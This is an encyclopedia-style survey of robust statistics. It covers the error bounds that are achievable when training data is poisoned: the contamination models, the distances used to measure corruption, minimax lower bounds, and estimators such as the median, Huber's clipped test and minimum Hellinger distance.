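# Error bounds for learning under data poisoning and distribution divergence

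## Poisoned training data and the distances used to measure them

Data poisoning is the corruption of the data that a statistical method or machine-learning system learns from. An attacker may add false records to a training set, or alter or delete genuine ones. Faulty sensors, copying errors and untrue survey answers can cause similar damage without an attacker. Error bounds describe how accurate a learner can still be when its data is poisoned. An upper bound is a guarantee that some method keeps its error below a stated amount, whatever form the corruption takes, as long as the size of the corruption stays within a stated limit. A lower bound is a proof that no method can guarantee an error below a given amount. Both require a measure of the corruption's size, usually a distance between the probability distribution behind the genuine data and the one behind the data the learner receives.

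Statisticians have studied the problem since the 1960s under the name of robust statistics. *Lecture 15* (Hopkins, Bahng and Zhang, 2026), notes from an MIT course on cryptography and machine learning, gives two interpretations of the same mathematics. In the security interpretation, an attacker inspects the training set and adds malicious points. In the statistical interpretation, there is no attacker, but the analyst assumes that the data follow a convenient distribution slightly different from the true one, and the formulas treat this mismatch as they would the attacker's changes.

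### An average with some false records

Suppose an analyst wants to estimate the average of some measurement. Clean records follow the standard normal distribution N(0,1), with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, but the analyst knows only the shape of the curve, not its centre. If somebody replaces 5% of the records with the value 100, the sample mean moves from about 0 to about 5. If the false value is 10,000, the sample mean moves to about 500. *Introduction to Robust Statistics*, a textbook chapter by Diakonikolas and Kane, notes that one sufficiently extreme record can shift the sample mean by any amount. The median, the value with half of the records on each side, moves much less. After the 5% replacement, it is the value with 0.50/0.95, or 52.6%, of the clean records below it instead of 50%, which is about 0.066. Larger false values do not move it any further.

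The *clean distribution*, P, is the one the analyst wants to know about. The *observed distribution* is the one the training data follow after contamination, here 95% N(0,1) and 5% the single value 100. The *contamination level*, ε, is the size of the change the adversary may make, here 0.05. The *loss* is a numerical penalty for a wrong answer. For an average, it is usually the gap between the estimate and the true average. *Generalized Resilience and Robust Statistics* (Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt, 2020) explicitly measures loss against the clean distribution, so a learner could describe the observed distribution perfectly and still incur a large loss.

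One attack on one estimator shows little about what a learner can guarantee. The standard yardstick is the *minimax risk*, which *Minimax Theory*, a set of lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University, defines as the smallest worst-case expected loss. With contamination in the picture, the worst case runs over attacks as well as over clean distributions:

minimax risk = inf (over estimators) sup (over clean distributions and attacks) E[loss].

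An estimator here is any rule that turns data into an answer, even one too slow for any computer to run, so a lower bound on the minimax risk applies to every algorithm.

In many problems the minimax risk is, up to constant factors, the sum of a *clean rate* and a *contamination term*. The clean rate is the error that a finite sample causes even without contamination. The contamination term depends on ε and does not shrink as the sample grows. For estimating the mean of a normal distribution with known spread from n records, the clean rate is 1/√n and the contamination term is of order ε. In the example above, the median's random error with 400 records is about 0.07, roughly the same as the shift the false records cause. With a million records, the random error drops to about 0.001, but the shift is still 0.066.

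More data cannot remove this error, because the adversary can make different clean distributions look identical. Suppose the clean average is either 0 or 0.25. The two bell curves overlap so much that an adversary who may change 5% of the probability can turn either one into the same half-and-half blend of the two. Even an unlimited supply of records would reveal only this blend, so any answer misses one of the two averages by at least 0.125. Diakonikolas and Kane prove the general version, in which the adversary can do this to any two clean distributions that are close enough together. (Statisticians call the largest gap in the target quantity between two such distributions the modulus of continuity.) *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems, describes Huber's contamination model as "quite pessimistic" because the error cannot go to zero when ε is constant.

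The same argument limits ε. An adversary who can change half of the probability can turn any two distributions into the same mixture, so nearly all guarantees assume ε below 1/2. The argument also explains why the learner has to assume something about the clean distribution. Suppose 99% of the records in a data set are 0 and 1% are a million. The true average is 10,000 if every record is genuine, but 0 if the millions are false. Without a restriction on what clean data can look like, the error has no bound even at ε = 0.01.

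### Three models of contamination

"The adversary changes 5% of the data" can mean several things. The literature uses three models most often.

- Under *Huber contamination*, which Peter Huber introduced in the 1960s, every record comes independently from the mixture (1 − ε)P + εQ. The adversary chooses Q freely but cannot touch the clean part.
- Under *total variation contamination*, every record comes independently from some distribution within total variation distance ε of P. Equivalently, the adversary removes up to ε of the clean probability and puts the same amount anywhere else.
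- Under *strong contamination*, n records first come from P. The adversary looks at all of them, then replaces up to εn with arbitrary values.

Suppose 1,000 records are drawn from N(0,1) and ε = 0.05. A Huber adversary mixes in about 50 false values but cannot affect the other 950. A total variation adversary can also delete a chosen part of the distribution, such as the lowest 5%, which lies below −1.645. Moving that mass to 0 is enough to raise the mean by 0.10 without introducing any outliers. A strong adversary can inspect the sample itself and pick out the 50 lowest records.

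Every Huber attack is also a total variation attack at the same ε, but the reverse is not true. How much harder total variation attacks are to handle depends on the task. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog, 2026) studies the task of deciding which of two known distributions produced the data. It proves that the number of records needed against total variation contamination at level ε is at most a constant multiple of the number needed against Huber contamination at level 2ε.

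The number of altered records is random in the first two models (50 on average in the example, give or take about 7), but the strong contamination model sets a fixed cap. Hopkins and colleagues account for this difference by doubling the budget, because the number of altered records exceeds 2εn only with a probability that falls exponentially in εn. A method that withstands strong contamination at level 2ε therefore withstands total variation contamination at level ε, except with that small probability. How much an adversary gains from seeing the sample is a harder question, studied in work from 2021 to 2026.

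Papers use these names inconsistently. Hopkins and colleagues give "Huber contamination" as a second name for the strong model, and *Statistical Estimation Under Distribution Shift* (Chao and Dobriban, 2023) treats total variation perturbations as corresponding to Huber's model. Equating the models is often harmless for rates that ignore constants, but it matters for exact constants. A total variation adversary with a 5% budget can produce the blend of two bell curves described above, whereas a Huber adversary with the same budget can merge only curves about half as far apart.

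### Five distances

Write p for the density of the clean distribution and q for the density of the observed one.

- Total variation distance: TV = ½∫|p − q|. This equals the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to the same event, and it lies between 0 and 1.
- Hellinger distance: H = √(∫(√p − √q)²), between 0 and √2.
- Kullback-Leibler divergence: KL(p‖q) = ∫ p log(p/q), the expected log likelihood ratio when the data come from p. It is not symmetric, and it is infinite if p gives probability to something that q rules out.
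- Chi-squared divergence: χ²(p‖q) = ∫(p − q)²/q, also asymmetric, and more sensitive still to places where q is small.
- Wasserstein distance: W₁ is the least average distance that probability mass must travel to turn one distribution into the other.

Total variation and Wasserstein distance can both be understood through couplings. A coupling pairs each clean record X with an observed record X′ so that the X's follow the clean distribution and the X′'s follow the observed one. Hopkins and colleagues illustrate this with coins. A fair coin can be turned into one that lands heads 55% of the time by keeping every head and changing one tail in ten to a head. The two sequences then disagree on 5% of tosses. No pairing can make them disagree less often, so the total variation distance between the coins is 0.05. In general, total variation is the smallest probability, over all couplings, that a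 record changed, P(X ≠ X′). Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that records move, E|X − X′|.

A corruption can be small in Wasserstein distance (W₁) and large in total variation (TV), or the reverse. Rounding normally distributed data to three decimal places moves each value by at most 0.0005, so W₁ is negligible, but TV is 1, its maximum, because the original distribution assigns probability zero to the set of rounded values. Changing one record in a thousand to a billion gives a TV of 0.001 and a W₁ of about a million. Chao and Dobriban motivate the Wasserstein measure with tissue images from different hospitals, where differences in imaging technique change every image slightly without creating outliers.

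Hellinger distance is useful because a test needs on the order of 1/H² independent records to tell two fixed distributions apart, where H is the Hellinger distance between them. Vallinayagam and colleagues build on this classical fact. No equally simple rule holds for total variation, as the attacks in the table below illustrate.

Two inequalities connect the likelihood-based measures to total variation:

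H²/2 ≤ TV ≤ H  and  TV ≤ √(KL/2).

The second is called Pinsker's inequality and holds for KL in either direction. KL is never larger than χ² in the same direction, so a bound on χ² limits KL, and a bound on KL limits total variation. The converses do not hold. For example, two distributions can be very close in total variation while KL is infinite. Wasserstein distance is not part of this chain because, unlike the others, it depends on the units of the data.

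### Two attacks on the same bell curve

Let the clean distribution be N(0,1). Attack A, from the opening example, replaces 5% of the data with the value 100. Attack B adds 0.1 to every record, so the observed distribution is N(0.1,1).

| | Attack A: 5% of records become 100 | Attack B: every record shifts by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Hellinger | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| KL of clean from observed, KL(p‖q) | 0.051 | 0.005 |
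| KL of observed from clean, KL(q‖p) | infinite | 0.005 |
| χ² of clean from observed | 0.053 | 0.010 |
| χ² of observed from clean | infinite | 0.010 |
| Wasserstein W₁ | 5 | 0.1 |
| Shift of the mean | 5 | 0.1 |
| Shift of the median | 0.066 | 0.1 |

Most entries take one line to check. In attack A, the observed density is 0.95 times the clean one everywhere except at the value 100, so KL(p‖q) is log(1/0.95) = 0.051 and H² is 2 − 2√0.95 = 0.051. For two normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and means δ apart, KL is δ²/2 in both directions, which gives 0.005 at δ = 0.1.

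Attacks A and B are nearly the same size in total variation, but A is about twenty times larger in H² and fifty times larger in Wasserstein distance. The H² values imply that detecting A takes on the order of 20 records and detecting B on the order of 400. This is plausible, since a single value of 100 reveals A, while a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation takes a few hundred records to distinguish from noise. In the inequality H²/2 ≤ TV ≤ H, the total variation of A is near the lower bound, as happens when a few records change drastically, and that of B is near the upper bound, as happens when the whole distribution changes slightly.

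If the adversary spread the false records evenly between 99.5 and 100.5 rather than placing them at exact values, KL(q‖p) would be about 250 instead of infinite. It would still be this large because such values are extremely unlikely under a standard normal distribution. By contrast, KL(p‖q) is at most log(1/(1 − ε)) for any choice of false data, because under Huber contamination the observed density is always at least (1 − ε) times the clean density.

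The choice of distance therefore determines which attacks the adversary can make. A total variation budget of 0.05 allows both attacks, and would still allow A if 100 were replaced by a billion. A Wasserstein budget of 0.1 allows B but not A, though the adversary could still move one record in a thousand to 100. A Hellinger budget of 0.1 allows B and also allows roughly 1% of the records to be extreme outliers. Any finite budget on KL(q‖p) excludes A. Huber's model excludes B at every ε below 1. Shifting the curve to the right lowers the density in its left tail, by 26% at −3 and by 63% at −10, while a Huber adversary with a 5% budget can lower the density by at most 5% at any point.

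The distances in the table do not rank the attacks by harm. A is larger on every distance listed, but a careful learner can undo it almost completely by discarding the values of 100. B leaves nothing to discard, because the observed distribution is still normal, and a learner who does not know about the shift has no reason to prefer 0 to 0.1 as the centre. The data also do not reveal how the shift came about. A distance constrains the resulting distribution, and different manipulations can produce the same one. An adversary could produce exactly N(0.1,1) by moving every record to the right by 0.1, or by leaving 96% of the records alone and moving the other 4% to the right by 2.5 on average. The average movement is 0.1 in both cases.

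When the learner estimates a whole distribution, the error is also measured by a distance, and the choice of distance affects how much contamination matters. In *Confidence regions and minimax rates in outlier-robust estimation on the probability simplex*, Bateni and Dalalyan (2019) consider an election poll in which some respondents hide their true intention. With n respondents, s candidates who have any support, and a fraction ε of false answers, they show that the minimax risk is of order √(s/n) + ε in total variation and √(s/n) + √ε in Hellinger distance. For 10,000 respondents, 4 candidates and 1% false answers, the sampling term √(s/n) is 0.02 in both cases, while the contamination term is 0.01 in total variation and 0.1 in Hellinger distance. The false answers therefore add less error than sampling does in total variation, but are the main source of error in Hellinger distance. The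 plain sample average achieves both rates, because a false answer can only be a vote for the wrong candidate and not an extreme value that pulls the average far off.

### Parametric models and nonparametric classes

Every guarantee rests on an assumption about the clean distribution, so the breadth of that assumption matters as much as ε. A *parametric model* is a family of distributions described by a fixed, finite number of parameters. The simplest example is the family N(θ,1), where the centre θ alone determines the distribution. In the preface to his textbook on nonparametric estimation, Tsybakov traces this approach to Ronald Fisher and notes that such models are only approximations, and often imprecise ones.

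A *nonparametric class* is a family limited only by some general property, with no fixed number of parameters. *Minimax Theory* considers an unknown curve m that links an input x between 0 and 1 to a noisy output, assuming only that the curve is nowhere steeper than some constant L. To estimate the curve's height at one point, the learner averages the outputs of records within a window around it. A wide window includes records where the curve has a different height, while a narrow one leaves too few records to average out the noise. The best width gives a clean rate of n^(−1/3), compared with n^(−1/2) for the centre of a bell curve. With d inputs, the rate is n^(−1/(d+2)). At 10,000 records, ignoring constants, the error is 0.01 for the bell curve, 0.05 for the curve with one input and 0.46 with ten.

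Contamination sometimes matters less in nonparametric problems, because the error on clean data shrinks so slowly that it far exceeds the effect of a few per cent of bad data. But an adversary can also exploit the learner's reliance on nearby records. In the one-input problem, the best window at 10,000 records is about 0.05 wide and holds roughly 500 clean records. An adversary allowed 5% contamination has 500 false records and can put all of them inside that window.

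## 1964 to 1991: how much bias a contaminated fraction can cause

The effect of contamination is easiest to calculate when estimating a single average from unlimited data. Peter Huber studied this case in a 1964 paper on estimating the centre of a distribution. His data come from the mixture (1 − ε)P + εQ, where P is a normal distribution with an unknown centre and ε is known. With unlimited data the random error vanishes, leaving only the *asymptotic bias*, the gap between the value the estimator settles on and the true centre. Huber asked which estimator has the smallest bias under the worst choice of the contaminating distribution Q. Hampel's (1992) *Introduction to Huber (1964) Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter* credits the paper with the first comprehensive mathematical definitions of what it means for a parametric model to hold only approximately.

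### The estimator with the smallest worst-case bias

Let the clean distribution be N(0,1). The sample mean settles on ε times the mean of Q, so its bias has no upper limit.

For the median, all that matters about a false record is which side of the median it falls on. The worst Q therefore puts every false record on the same side, say far to the right. The median settles on the point b that has half of all records below it, and only clean records lie down there, so (1 − ε)Φ(b) = 1/2, where Φ(b) is the probability that a standard normal value falls below b. The lecture slides of Loh (2023), *Robust statistics*, solve this for the worst bias:

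b = Φ⁻¹(1/(2(1 − ε))).

At ε = 0.05 this is 0.066 standard deviations, the shift in the earlier example, and at ε = 0.1 it is 0.14. It grows without limit as ε approaches 1/2.

Huber proved that no translation-equivariant estimator has a worst-case bias smaller than b, the median's worst-case bias. An estimator is translation-equivariant if adding a constant to every record adds the same constant to the estimate. In Loh's sketch of the proof, one permitted contamination of N(0,1) produces a distribution symmetric around b, and another produces a copy of it centred on −b. An equivariant estimator's estimates for the two distributions must differ by exactly 2b. The true centre is 0 in both cases, so at least one estimate is wrong by b or more.

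The 1964 paper also has a result about random error, under the stronger assumption that Q is symmetric around the true centre. Q then causes no bias, and the adversary can only make the estimate more variable. Huber looked for the estimator with the smallest worst-case variance among M-estimators, which choose the centre that minimises a total penalty on the distances to the records. The best penalty is quadratic up to a distance k and linear beyond it, so a record further away than k affects the estimate no more than one at k. The best k is about 1.40 at ε = 0.05 and 1.14 at ε = 0.1. A very large k gives the sample mean and a k near zero gives the median, so *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter* (Huber, 1992, a reprint of the 1964 paper) describes the new estimators as intermediaries between the two.

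The symmetry assumption matters a great deal in practice. Fraiman, Yohai and Zamar (2001), in *Optimal Robust M-Estimates of Location*, simulated normal samples with false records at 4.0 and computed standard 95% confidence intervals around a Huber estimator with k = 1.345. With 10% contamination, the intervals contained the true centre 91% of the time at 20 records, 67% at 100 and 39% at 200. More data narrowed the intervals but did not reduce the bias. At 200 records the average interval extended 0.175 on either side of the estimate, and the estimator's bias at ε = 0.1 is about 0.18. The median's bias would have been at most 0.14.

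### Clipping the likelihood ratio

In 1965 Huber studied how to test which of two known distributions, P0 or P1, the data come from, again when up to a fraction ε of the data is contaminated. For clean data, the best test multiplies the likelihood ratios p1(x)/p0(x) of all the records and chooses P1 if the product is large enough.

One false record can reverse the result of this test. If P0 is N(0,1) and P1 is N(1,1), the ratio for a record x is e^(x − 1/2). The product of these ratios depends on the data only through the sample mean, as Chen, Gao and Ren (2015) note in *A General Decision Theory for Huber's ε-Contamination Model*. On the log scale, a typical record from P0 contributes −0.5, which favours P0. A false record at 100 contributes +99.5 and cancels about 200 typical records.

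Huber's test limits what any one record can contribute. It replaces every ratio below a lower threshold c with c and every ratio above an upper threshold C with C, then multiplies the ratios as before. In the example with ε = 0.05, the thresholds are about 0.39 and 2.6, so a record with value 100 counts no more than one with value 1.45.

The thresholds come from working out the adversary's best attack, which Vallinayagam and colleagues restate in modern notation. Suppose the clean data come from P0. False records do most damage where p1/p0 is highest, because the data there look most like P1. But adding records there also raises the observed density, which brings the ratio down. The best attack fills in the region where the ratio is highest until the ratio is level across it, and the level it reaches when the budget runs out is C. If H is the region where p1/p0 exceeds C, the condition for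 spending exactly ε is

P1(H)/C − P0(H) = ε/(1 − ε).

The lower threshold c comes from the mirror-image attack on P1. The likelihood ratio between the two attacked distributions then equals the clipped ratio.

This makes the clipped test optimal for two reasons. The clipped test is the likelihood ratio test for this pair of attacks, so no other test does better against them. And no other attack hurts the clipped test more. Under Huber contamination the observed density is at least (1 − ε)p0 everywhere, so for any t between c and C, the clipped ratio is at most t with probability at least (1 − ε) times the probability of the same event under P0. The attack just described lowers the probability to that minimum for every such t at once, so it makes the data look as much like P1 as any attack can. Huber called the two attacked distributions *least favourable*.

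The thresholds depend on ε because they mark where the adversary's budget runs out. In the example, C is about 4.9 at ε = 0.01, 2.6 at 0.05 and 1.9 at 0.1. Thresholds that are too narrow discard evidence from clean records. Thresholds that are too wide let a few false records change the decision, and this error can be severe. Vallinayagam and colleagues construct a pair of distributions on three values for which a test calibrated to a slightly too small ε becomes no better than guessing as the sample grows. Chen and colleagues object that the test is not usable in practice, since nobody can estimate ε from the data without knowing something about Q.

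When ε reaches about 0.277, both thresholds in the example equal 1, so every record has a clipped ratio of 1 and the data give no information about which distribution is true. At that point ε/(1 − ε) equals the total variation distance between N(0,1) and N(1,1), which is about 0.383.

### Two clean distributions that become one

The same thing happens for any pair of distributions. Suppose P0 and P1 have densities p0 and p1, and TV(P0, P1) = ε/(1 − ε). Write (p1 − p0)₊ for the amount by which p1 exceeds p0, counted as zero wherever it does not. The total of this excess over all values is the total variation distance, ε/(1 − ε), and the total of (p0 − p1)₊ is the same. Dividing each excess by its total gives two probability densities, which will serve as the false data:

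q0 = (p1 − p0)₊ × (1 − ε)/ε  and  q1 = (p0 − p1)₊ × (1 − ε)/ε.

If the clean distribution is P0, the adversary mixes in q0. The observed density is

(1 − ε)p0 + εq0 = (1 − ε)[p0 + (p1 − p0)₊] = (1 − ε) max(p0, p1).

If the clean distribution is P1, the adversary mixes in q1, and the observed density is again

(1 − ε)p1 + εq1 = (1 − ε) max(p0, p1).

The learner sees the same distribution either way.

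For example, when ε = 0.05, the distance ε/(1 − ε) is 0.0526, which is the distance between a coin that lands heads 50% of the time and one that lands heads 55.26% of the time. If the adversary replaces a random 5% of the first coin's tosses with heads, the result is 0.95 × 0.50 + 0.05 = 52.5% heads. If it replaces a random 5% of the second coin's tosses with tails, the result is 0.95 × 0.5526 = 52.5% heads. Because the two results are the same, no number of tosses will show which coin was used.

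Now let T(P) be the quantity being estimated. Any estimate's distances from T(P0) and T(P1) add up to at least the gap between T(P0) and T(P1). The estimate has the same distribution in both cases because the data do, so in at least one case the expected error is at least half the gap. This holds for any sample size and for randomized estimators. If P0 and P1 are closer together than ε/(1 − ε), the adversary can use the rest of its budget to add identical false records in both cases.

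A total variation adversary can do this to distributions up to 2ε apart by moving each halfway towards the other.

### The modulus of continuity

The construction turns a question about attacks into one about clean distributions only: how far apart can the targets be when the distributions are close? The answer is the *modulus of continuity*,

ω(δ) = sup { |T(P0) − T(P1)| : P0 and P1 in the clean class, TV(P0, P1) ≤ δ }.

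The unavoidable error is at least ½ω(ε/(1 − ε)) under Huber contamination and at least ½ω(2ε) under total variation contamination. In *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model*, Chen, Gao and Ren (2017) use the Huber bound as the contamination term in a general lower bound and trace the modulus ω to 1991 work by the statisticians David Donoho and Richard Liu.

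Donoho and Liu had already shown in 1988 that an estimator need not do much worse than this lower bound. Their *minimum distance estimator* finds the distribution in the clean class closest to the observed one and reports the target's value for that distribution. With unlimited data, its error is at most ω(2ε).

The proof takes only a few lines. Let P be the clean distribution, R the observed one and P̂ the estimator's choice.

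1. The contamination level limits the distance between P and R, so TV(P, R) ≤ ε.
2. P is itself in the clean class, and P̂ is the member closest to R. So TV(P̂, R) ≤ TV(P, R) ≤ ε.
3. By the triangle inequality, TV(P̂, P) ≤ TV(P̂, R) + TV(R, P) ≤ 2ε.
4. P̂ and P are both in the clean class and within 2ε of each other, so their targets differ by at most ω(2ε).

The proof holds even if R lies outside the clean class. The analyst does not need to know ε to use the estimator. Zhu and colleagues point out that an analyst who does know ε can skip the search for the closest distribution, since any member of the class within ε of R gives the same guarantee. The proof uses only the symmetry and triangle inequality of total variation, so it also works for Hellinger and Wasserstein distance if the modulus is redefined in terms of the chosen distance. The proof does not work for KL divergence, which has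 neither property.

Under total variation contamination, the best possible error with unlimited data therefore lies between ½ω(2ε) and ω(2ε). For Huber contamination, a small change to the estimator gives equally close bounds. The analyst picks any P̂ in the clean class that could have produced R, meaning the density of R is at least (1 − ε) times that of P̂ everywhere. The same is true of P, so the density of R is at least (1 − ε) max(p, p̂). Since max(p, p̂) integrates to 1 + TV(P, P̂) and the density of R integrates to 1, TV(P, P̂) is at most ε/(1 − ε). The error is then at most ω(ε/(1 − ε)), which is twice the lower bound.

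For some other losses, the modulus can be much larger than the unavoidable error, for example in certain problems where every data point moves a little.

### The normal mean

For normal distributions with standard deviation 1 the modulus has an exact formula. The curves N(0,1) and N(d,1) cross at d/2, and the total variation distance between them is 2Φ(d/2) − 1. Setting this equal to ε/(1 − ε) gives

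Φ(d/2) = 1/(2(1 − ε)),  so  d/2 = Φ⁻¹(1/(2(1 − ε))).

The median's worst bias is exactly half the modulus. Huber showed in 1964 that no translation-equivariant estimator can beat the median. The two-point argument extends this result to all estimators when they are judged by worst-case error.

The median is also optimal against a total variation adversary. The worst attack moves a fraction ε of the data from below the median to above it, which shifts the median to Φ⁻¹(1/2 + ε), and this is half of ω(2ε). In standard deviations, the limits are:

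| ε | Median's worst bias, Huber contamination | Median's worst bias, total variation contamination | Donoho and Liu's guarantee, ω(2ε) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.013 | 0.025 | 0.050 |
| 0.05 | 0.066 | 0.126 | 0.251 |
| 0.10 | 0.140 | 0.253 | 0.507 |
| 0.20 | 0.319 | 0.524 | 1.049 |
| 0.40 | 0.967 | 1.282 | 2.563 |

The median's entries are also the unavoidable errors. For small ε, the Huber column is close to 1.25ε and the total variation column is close to 2.5ε, so contamination that deletes data as well as adding it causes roughly twice the bias. The sample mean has no entry because its worst bias is infinite in every row.

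These small numbers depend heavily on the assumption that the clean data are normal. Suppose the analyst knows only that the clean distribution has a standard deviation of at most 1. Let P0 put 90% of its probability on 0 and 10% on −3.33, and let P1 put 90% on 0 and 10% on +3.33. Both have a standard deviation of 1, and their means are −0.33 and 0.33. A total variation adversary with ε = 0.05 can turn either into the same distribution, with 90% on 0 and 5% on each of −3.33 and +3.33. The unavoidable error is therefore at least 0.33, compared with 0.126 for normal data.

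No other pair of distributions in this wider class gives the adversary a larger gap between the means. Two distributions at distance 2ε have a common part that remains after deleting a fraction 2ε from each. Deleting that fraction from a distribution with standard deviation 1 moves its mean by at most √(2ε/(1 − 2ε)), so the two means differ by at most twice this amount. At ε = 0.05 that is 0.67, the gap in the example. Zhu and colleagues develop this argument into a general method. The unavoidable error in this class grows like √ε, whereas for normal data it grows like ε. At ε = 0.01 the unavoidable error is 0.143, nearly six times the figure for normal data.

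### Finite samples, many dimensions and computation

Nearly all of this theory assumes that the learner knows the observed distribution exactly. With a finite sample, the minimum distance estimator in its simplest form does not work. The total variation distance between a normal curve and any finite list of records is 1, as it is for rounded data, so every normal curve is equally far from the data and minimizing the distance does not single one out. Zhu and colleagues describe a solution, which Donoho and Liu analysed for the normal mean in 1988. It compares the distributions only on events of the form "the value is above t", because a sample estimates the probabilities of all such events accurately and simultaneously. General error rates for finite contaminated samples followed between 2015 and 2018.

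Huber obtained one exact finite-sample result, in 1968. For an interval of fixed width around the estimate, he found the estimator that minimises the worst-case probability of the true centre lying above the interval or below it, whichever probability is larger. Fraiman and colleagues call getting from this result to a usable confidence interval "by no means straightforward" and give a large-sample approximation. For 95% intervals with 10% contamination, their best cut-off k falls from 0.79 at 20 records to 0.34 at 500, which brings the estimator closer to the median. The interval extends 0.62 to either side of the estimate at 20 records and 0.24 at 500. More data cannot reduce this half-width below 0.14, the unavoidable error at that contamination level.

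The theory also largely left out how error grows with the number of measurements per record. The *breakdown point*, a classical measure of robustness, is roughly the fraction of records an adversary must replace to move an estimate arbitrarily far. It is zero for the mean and just under one half for the median. It does not measure how far the estimate moves before it breaks down, which can be a long way in many dimensions. For example, if the estimate is the median of each coordinate taken separately and ε = 0.05, false records far out along the diagonal shift every coordinate by 0.066. In 100 dimensions the combined error is 0.066 × √100 = 0.66, although the breakdown point is still high.

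The modulus shows that this error is avoidable. The total variation distance between two normal distributions with independent coordinates and standard deviation 1 depends only on the straight-line distance between their centres, so ω is the same in 100 dimensions as in one. In 1975 John Tukey proposed an estimator that comes within a constant factor of this limit. It scores each candidate centre by the smallest number of records that a flat surface through that point can leave on one side. The estimate, *Tukey's median*, is the point with the highest score. Chen and colleagues prove that with n records in d dimensions its error is of order √(d/n) + ε, while the coordinate-by-coordinate median can have an error of order √d × (1/√n + ε).

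But Tukey's median is very hard to compute. Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024) note in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* that the problem is NP-hard in high dimensions, so no known algorithm solves it in a reasonable time for every data set. The minimum distance estimator has a similar weakness, because its definition does not include a method for searching the clean class. Chen and colleagues extend Tukey's idea to covariance matrices, but they describe their estimators as mainly of theoretical interest in high dimensions and recommend them for practical use only up to about ten dimensions.

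## 1977 to 2026: distances based on likelihood ratios

Estimators that resist contamination usually lose some accuracy on clean data. On clean, normally distributed data, the median needs about 57% more records than the mean to reach the same accuracy. Beran (1977), in *Minimum Hellinger Distance Estimates for Parametric Models*, introduced an estimator that resists outliers and still matches the best possible accuracy on large clean samples. It chooses the model closest to the data in Hellinger distance.

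### Minimum Hellinger estimation

A finite list of records has no density, so Beran's method first smooths the records into a density g, for example by replacing each record with a narrow bump and averaging the bumps. It then picks the member f of the parametric model with the smallest Hellinger distance from g. Since H² = 2 − 2∫√(fg), this is the member with the largest overlap ∫√(fg).

Suppose 95% of the observed distribution is N(0,1) and the other 5% is N(100,1). Its overlap is 0.97 with N(0,1), 0.22 with N(100,1), and only 0.04 with N(5,1), which is centred on the sample mean. The Hellinger estimate is therefore almost exactly 0.

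On clean data, the Hellinger estimator does as well as maximum likelihood because the two solve nearly the same equation. Let s be the derivative of log f with respect to the parameter. Maximum likelihood solves ∫ s g = 0, while the Hellinger estimator solves ∫ s g √(f/g) = 0, which weights the observed density g by √(f/g). When the data fit the model, this weight is close to 1 everywhere and the two methods agree. Where false records push g far above f, the weight is close to 0.

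Maximum likelihood, which amounts to minimising KL divergence, has no such weight. Kepplinger and Vidyashankar (2025), in *Minimum Hellinger Distance Estimators for Complex Survey Designs*, applied maximum likelihood and minimum Hellinger distance estimation to answers about water consumption in a US health survey. A few extreme answers strongly biased the maximum likelihood estimate but had little effect on the Hellinger estimate.

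The influence curve, a classical measure of robustness, does not show this difference because it describes the effect of a vanishingly small fraction of false data at a single value. Such a small fraction barely raises g above f, so the weight stays near 1 and the estimator looks as fragile as the sample mean. Lindsay, in *Efficiency Versus Robustness*, explains why the curve is a poor measure of robustness here and proves that the estimator has a breakdown point of 50%.

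Beran's 1977 optimality result covers only a small Hellinger neighbourhood of the model. Beran's later paper, *Asymptotic Lower Bounds for Risk in Robust Estimation*, uses neighbourhoods with a radius of order 1/√n. With 10,000 records and a radius of 0.01, an adversary could shift a whole normal curve by 0.02, twice the standard error of the mean. The same radius allows a false fraction of only 0.0001, or one record. The theory is therefore better suited to models that are slightly wrong everywhere than to data with 5% outliers. *Efficient Robust Estimates in Parametric Models* concedes that the theory also leaves out rounding, because rounding is a maximal change in Hellinger distance too.

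Smoothing becomes difficult when each record has many measurements. For densities with two derivatives, Kepplinger and Vidyashankar give a rate of n^(−2/(4+d)) for the smoothed density, where n is the number of records and d is the number of measurements in each. At 10,000 records, ignoring constants, this rate is 0.025 for one measurement and 0.27 for ten.

### Tests between Hellinger balls

Lucien Le Cam and Lucien Birgé used Hellinger distance for a different reason, which is that it behaves simply when records are independent. Let ρ = ∫√(p0p1) = 1 − H²/2 be the overlap of two distributions for one record. For n independent records the overlap is ρⁿ. The two error probabilities of the best test add up to the integral of the smaller of the two sample densities. The smaller of two numbers is never more than the square root of their product, so

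sum of errors ≤ ρⁿ = (1 − H²/2)ⁿ ≤ exp(−nH²/2).

For N(0,1) and N(0.1,1), H² is 0.0025, and the bound is 0.61 at 400 records and 0.007 at 4,000.

Le Cam and Birgé extended this result to contaminated data. Their observed distribution may lie anywhere within Hellinger distance τ of P0, or anywhere within τ of P1. Chen and colleagues give their bound on the sum of the two worst-case errors as

2 exp(−n(H − 2τ)²/2),  for 2τ < H,

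where H is the distance between P0 and P1. The contamination uses up 2τ of the distance, and the rest determines how many records the test needs.

Modak, Balakrishnan and Suresh (2025), in *On Robust Hypothesis Testing with respect to the Hellinger Distance*, give an explicit test of this kind. Up to a constant factor, each record x receives the score

(√p0(x) − √p1(x)) / (√p0(x) + √p1(x)),

and the test chooses P0 if the average score is positive. It works for every radius at which the two balls do not touch. The score always lies between −1 and 1. For N(0,1) against N(1,1), a record at 0 scores 0.12 and a false record at 100 scores −1, so the false record cancels about eight typical ones. In the ordinary likelihood ratio test it cancels about 200. Unlike Huber's clipped test, this one does not require the analyst to know the contamination level.

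Modak and colleagues also consider the case where the data follow neither candidate distribution and the aim is to pick the closer one. Maximum likelihood can fail badly at this. Suppose the data are uniform on [0, 1] and the candidates are uniform on [−1, 1] and on [0.01, 1.01]. The second candidate is much closer, but a single record below 0.01 has probability zero under it and makes maximum likelihood choose the first. With 500 records, this happens 99% of the time. Yannick Baraud's test, which uses bounded scores, succeeds whenever one candidate's squared Hellinger distance from the data distribution is at least 5.8 times the other's. Modak and colleagues prove that no test can succeed in general when the ratio is below 3.4.

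### From ε to √ε

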